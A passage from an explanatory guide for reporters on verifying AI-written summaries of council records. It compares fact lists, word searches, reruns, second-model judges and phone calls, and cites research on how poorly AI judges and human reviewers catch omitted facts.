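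A reporter should make the list before reading the summary, because the summary can influence what they look for in the record. A reporter who has just read that the board voted "4–3 not to renew" may look for those words in the minutes, find them and stop. For a long record, the reporter can build the list from the agenda, the roll calls, the consent calendar and a search for dollar signs. The list could still omit a remark in the debate that changes the story.

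### Searching for words, rerunning the prompt and phoning

A word search is quicker than a full list. The reporter searches the record for "not", "unless", "except", "denied" and "failed", then compares each matching sentence with the summary. In the Harlan record, searching for "not" finds the vote and searching for "unless" finds the audit condition, but searching for "except" finds nothing because the staff wrote "excluding". Searching for "exc" would catch both words. Searching for "n't", "subject to" and "pending" also helps, as does starting with the results nearest to motions and votes.

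The search should also cover the summary, to catch false denials like those in the AI scribes' notes. Searching a transcript won't find a "not" that the speech recognizer dropped.

Rerunning the prompt exposes errors that vary between runs. If the billing criticism appears in only one of five summaries, the model probably made it up. Comparing the runs can also recover some omitted facts. If a model leaves a fact out of half its summaries and the runs are independent, all five will omit it only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). But if the model leaves the fact out 95% of the time, as it might with a routine consent item, all five will omit it about 77% of the time (0.95⁵).

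Of these checks, only phoning someone who was there can catch a mistake in the record itself. It works best with an open question, such as "What did the board decide about Harlan?", since a busy official may just say yes to "Did the board drop Harlan?" The reporter can then ask what else at the meeting mattered. After a 4–3 vote, it makes sense to call someone from each side as well as the clerk, because a member who lost may describe the condition differently from one who won.

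### What a second model notices

Many newsrooms would prefer to have another model do the checking. Models are fairly good at judging whether a source supports a claim. Lee and colleagues had models judge news summaries that people had labeled as faithful or not. With the better of two prompts for each set of summaries, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 75% on one set and 79% on another. These scores average its accuracy on faithful and unfaithful summaries, so random guessing would score about 50%.

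Models in the experiment also had up to five rounds to correct the summaries they judged unfaithful. A model changed far fewer of the faulty summaries when it judged and corrected them in the same session. Reporters should therefore open a new conversation when they ask a chatbot to check a summary, although the experiment used older models and nobody has tested this on council records.

Fox and colleagues then tested whether AI judges find omissions as easily as additions. They took notes of medical consultations, which they had corrected to match the transcripts, and made 293 flawed copies with a fact missing and 202 with a fact added or altered. A judge model read the transcript and rated the flawed copy and the corrected original separately. The table shows how often the flawed copy got the worse rating, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

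| What the judge had to do | Added or altered fact | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the transcript supports the note, yes or no | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Score that support from 0 to 10 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Score support and completeness | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Score both, eight times, and combine the scores | 0.939 | 0.634 |

Asking the judge about completeness helps a little, and so does asking it eight times, but even the best design's score on omissions is much closer to chance than to its score on additions. A newsroom also has only one summary and no perfect copy to compare it with. When the best design judged notes one at a time, it flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference too small to be useful. The judges in the table came from OpenAI's GPT family, and a Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and additions. Giving a GPT judge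 more time to reason raised its score on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of notes, but its score on additions rose too.

The weakness also appears outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked which were missing. Answers were scored with F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). A model that lists everything gets perfect recall but a poor F1.

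| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of removing real ones, the three models they tried scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. They think removals are harder to detect because a model's attention works by looking up pieces of text, and a gap contains nothing to look up. In line with this, putting the words "missing line" in each gap raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run without reasoning, from 66.9 to 83.3. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so a single dropped condition may be especially hard to catch.

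Newer models have replaced all of these and may score much higher on AbsenceBench, since an ordinary file-comparison program can solve it perfectly. Such a program can't check a summary, because a summary rewords nearly everything it keeps. The judges in Fox and colleagues' 2026 tests had the harder task of checking summaries.

### Giving the second model a list

What helped in those tests was to stop asking whether anything was missing. Fox and colleagues built a system that works like a reporter who lists facts before opening the summary:

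1. A model extracts about 39 important facts from the transcript without seeing the note.
2. It drops weak or duplicate facts and grades how serious it would be to lose each of the others.
3. It looks for each fact in the note and marks it as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The system caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt that had the model list the facts and then check them, with plenty of room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. The system cost about 45 cents a note and the prompt about 5 cents, though a long meeting would cost more to check than a consultation. The system identifies the missing fact, while the prompt returns only a score.

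How a newsroom reads the results also matters, because an overall percentage can hide an omission. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact in 38 barely changes the total. In a smaller test, a cutoff on that percentage caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% at the same rate of false alarms. An editor should therefore reject a summary that lacks the vote's main condition, however many other facts it contains.

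Like a reporter's list, the system is weak at catching added or altered facts. Its coverage score for these errors was only 0.661, compared with 0.939 for the best ordinary judge, so a newsroom would still need a separate check that the record supports the summary. The single prompt did well on both coverage and support.

Passing either check is not very reassuring. If 30 of 100 summaries omit something important, then at the rates above the prompt would flag about 11 of those 30 and 4 of the other 70. Of the 85 summaries that passed, 19 would still have an omission, so passing lowers the risk from 30% to about 22%. For summaries that passed the best ordinary judge, the risk would still be nearly 30%.

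Both methods almost always failed when a fact was missing from its proper place but still appeared elsewhere in the note. Of 57 such cases, the system caught none and the prompt caught four. A council summary could have the same fault if it omitted the audit condition from its account of the vote but mentioned an audit in its account of the debate.

The rates also changed on real notes from commercial scribes, where the prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission but also 44% of those that reviewers had cleared. A stricter cutoff lowered those rates to 32% and 5%. A newsroom would have to set its own cutoff using a hand-labeled evaluation set.

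### Other ways to detect an omission

EmbedKDECheck, a method published in 2025 for medical summaries, looks for omissions without using a list. According to Lin and colleagues, it turns the source and the summary into embeddings and estimates which regions of the source the summary does not cover. This takes little compute, but the method ignores importance, so it can flag missing small talk as an omission.

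It may also be too coarse to catch single details. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested an English adaptation of it on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair lacked a particular fact. For example, "nearly three quarters" of primary schools became "a large share". The adaptation scored 0.501, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether the summary had an omission scored 0.552.

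Their own method changes the record instead of examining the summary. For a summary of T tokens, it first calculates the average log-probability that a model assigns to them:

ℓ(summary | record) = (1/T) × Σ log P(token | record, earlier tokens)

It then replaces one fact in the record, recalculates, and measures the drop:

drop = ℓ(summary | record) − ℓ(summary | altered record)

If the researchers changed "4–3" in the Harlan minutes to "5–2", the probability of a summary that includes "4–3" would fall sharply, while the probability of one without the tally would hardly change. A small drop therefore suggests that the summary omits the fact. With several replacements for each fact, the method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on four small, older models. But rewording the record without changing its meaning also changed the probabilities, and adjusting for this lowered the scores to about 0.6.

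Someone still has to choose the fact to test, so the method can't catch a condition nobody thought to look for. It also requires token probabilities, which a chatbot window doesn't show.

Deciding which facts matter is the harder part. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025) weighted each fact by its importance to a simulated diagnosis. A newsroom could similarly ask whether a missing fact would change the headline.

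Lin and colleagues trained their system on clinicians' past summaries instead. Two clinicians reviewed up to ten of its strongest flags for each of 25 patients, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary. A comparison system that used a language model to judge importance averaged 3.3. The trained system cost 3 to 13 cents a summary and took under 20 seconds. A reviewer would still have to dismiss a large share of its flags, which is acceptable if each takes a few seconds to check.

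### Why two models can share an error

Two models can agree on the same mistake, even if different companies made them.

Two AI models may make the same mistake because they received the same faulty transcript or cut-off contract. They may also make the same wrong guess about a confusing passage because both learned from large amounts of similar text. And they may share a weakness in how they work, as the GPT and Gemini judges did with omissions.

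A newsroom can reduce the overlap by giving the second model different material, such as the signed minutes instead of the transcript, or a different task. A model that lists the votes without seeing the summary is a more independent check than one that is shown the summary and asked whether it is accurate.

### The checks compared

In this table, **M** marks results that researchers have measured, mostly on medical notes, and **R** marks those based on reasoning or single cases.

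| Check | Omission | Dropped caveat | Negation error | Status error | Unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every claim | No (R) | If it is in the same passage (R) | Yes (R) | Yes, if the reporter also checks dates (R) | Yes (R) |
| List facts before reading the summary | Yes, if on the list (R) | Yes, if on the list (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | No (R) |
| Search for negative and limiting words | Rarely (R) | Often (R) | Often (R) | Sometimes (R) | Rarely (R) |
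| Rerun the prompt | If it varies (R) | If it varies (R) | If it varies (R) | If it varies (R) | If it varies (R) |
| Ask a second model an open question | Barely (M) | Probably not often (R) | Poor for small models (M) | Unclear (R) | Often (M) |
| Give a second model a list of facts | About a quarter to a third (M) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Some (R) | Depends on the design (M) |
| Phone someone who was there | If they remember it (R) | If they remember it (R) | Yes (R) | Yes (R) | Usually (R) |

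Tracing claims, listing facts and searching for words, the three checks that people do with the record itself, are all marked R because nobody seems to have measured how many errors reporters catch with them. Listing facts has the best indirect support, because models found more omissions when they did the same.

### How well people check

Human review is less dependable than newsroom policies imply. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors, who did not have the source document in front of them, caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. Across the published studies Fox and colleagues collected, people caught between about 25% and 92% of errors, with higher rates on easier tasks.

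Unlike the AI judges, the doctors were no worse at catching omissions than at catching other errors, perhaps because a doctor knows what a reply to a patient should contain. A reporter who has covered the council for years has some of the same advantage.

The low catch rate is consistent with over-reliance, which means accepting a computer's answer without enough scrutiny, but it could also result from ordinary haste. To tell the two apart, an experiment would have to give two groups the same draft and let one group believe that a colleague had written it.

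A newsroom can test its reviewers by planting errors. An editor could delete one condition from each of 20 summaries, mix them with others, and count how many a reviewer catches before publication. If the reviewer caught six, the catch rate would be 30%, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 54%. That estimate is imprecise, but it would show the editor that one quick review is not enough.

Some newsrooms have added an automatic check before the human one. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes the process at the newspaper VG, which publishes about 200 articles a day. One model proposes headlines, search terms and similar items for each article, and a second model reviews these suggestions before any journalist sees them. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across all the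 newsrooms using the system. A journalist checks the suggestions that remain, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. Trattner doesn't report how many of the rejections were justified or how many errors passed.

When The Daily Beast tried using AI to write 150-word summaries of news stories, an error got through despite guardrails, according to Arana (2026) in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*.

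### Why the author checks fastest

Trattner also asked how long checking takes. At Bergens Tidende, a regional daily in Norway, AI writes a short version of a finished story, and the story's reporter checks it. Jan Stian Vold, the paper's development editor, estimates that the check takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. An editor's review adds another minute or two.

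Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or because it omits what the reporter thinks is the most important point. The reporter can spot that omission quickly, without rereading the story, because they have just written it and already know its main facts.

These are one editor's estimates, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund the research center he directs. Surveys of office workers have found much worse results. In one, employees estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. Trattner points out that this job often falls to someone who first has to find out the right answer.

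A reporter with an AI summary of a 300-page audit usually doesn't know the material well enough to spot the summary's errors. A newsroom can catch more of them by giving each summary to whoever knows the subject best, such as the reporter who read last year's audit. Even that person can miss a mix-up, as the Sacramento Bee's reporters did in the AI version of their own story.

### What time is left to save?

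If a reporter has to read the whole record to check a summary for omissions, the summary saves little time on a single record the reporter would have read anyway. A 16,000-word transcript of a three-hour meeting takes about 67 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Reading the summary and tracing its claims adds to that time, and the reporter saves time only on the writing.

The calculation changes when there are more records than anyone can read. Suppose one reporter is responsible for 20 such meetings a week. These are illustrative times:

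| Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Read all 20 transcripts | 22 hours | – |
| Read 20 summaries of 200 words | – | 17 minutes |
| List votes and payments from each record | – | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Read the two most promising transcripts in full | – | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Total | 22 hours | About 6 hours |

The reporter saves 16 hours but leaves 18 transcripts unread, and will miss anything important that is in neither the summary nor the list. A reporter who used to read all 20 would lose coverage, but one who could only ever read two would gain a rough view of the other 18.

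Newsrooms that report large time savings tend to use AI in this second way. The Norwegian newspaper iTromsø built a tool for finding relevant documents, and its journalists now spend five minutes on a search that used to take two hours, then start calling sources, according to WAN-IFRA's *a small norwegian newsroom punches above its weight* (2025). The tool helped produce six cover stories in a week. CNTI's *AI Applications in Investigative Journalism* (2026) describes how the Atlanta Journal-Constitution used machine learning to narrow over 100,000 regulatory documents to about 6,000 that probably involved sexual misconduct by doctors.

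CNTI's review of 44 studies also found that AI speeds up some investigative tasks without reducing the overall labor, because the patterns it finds still need rigorous verification. So a newsroom should expect to find more leads but need just as many reporters.

### How much checking each use needs

How much checking a summary needs depends on the harm an error could cause, which ranges from an afternoon wasted on a bad tip to a reputation ruined by a false accusation. The scale below is a proposal based on the evidence above, and no newsroom seems to have tested it as a whole.

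| Use of the summary | Minimum check | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A tip about which record to open | Read the record's votes and payments as well as the summary. | A story in the debate |
| A question to an official | Trace the claim behind the question and read the whole agenda item. | A later decision in another record |
| A routine published item | List the facts in the agenda item first, then trace every claim, search for negatives and confirm the wording of the motion. | An error in the minutes or transcript |
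| A count or trend across many records | Measure the error rate on an evaluation set. | Vague definitions |
| A claim that the files contain nothing | Test the search and sample the rejected pages. | Records missing from the release |
| An accusation against a named person or company | Read the full record and related documents, play the recording, have a second person list the facts independently, and call the accused. | An error or omission in every available source |

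A summary can need more checking within a day if the reporter starts using it differently. A reporter might open the Harlan minutes because of a one-line summary, which needs very little checking. If the story then becomes that Harlan is refusing an audit, the reporter has to read everything the board received and call the company, which may have filed the audit that morning.
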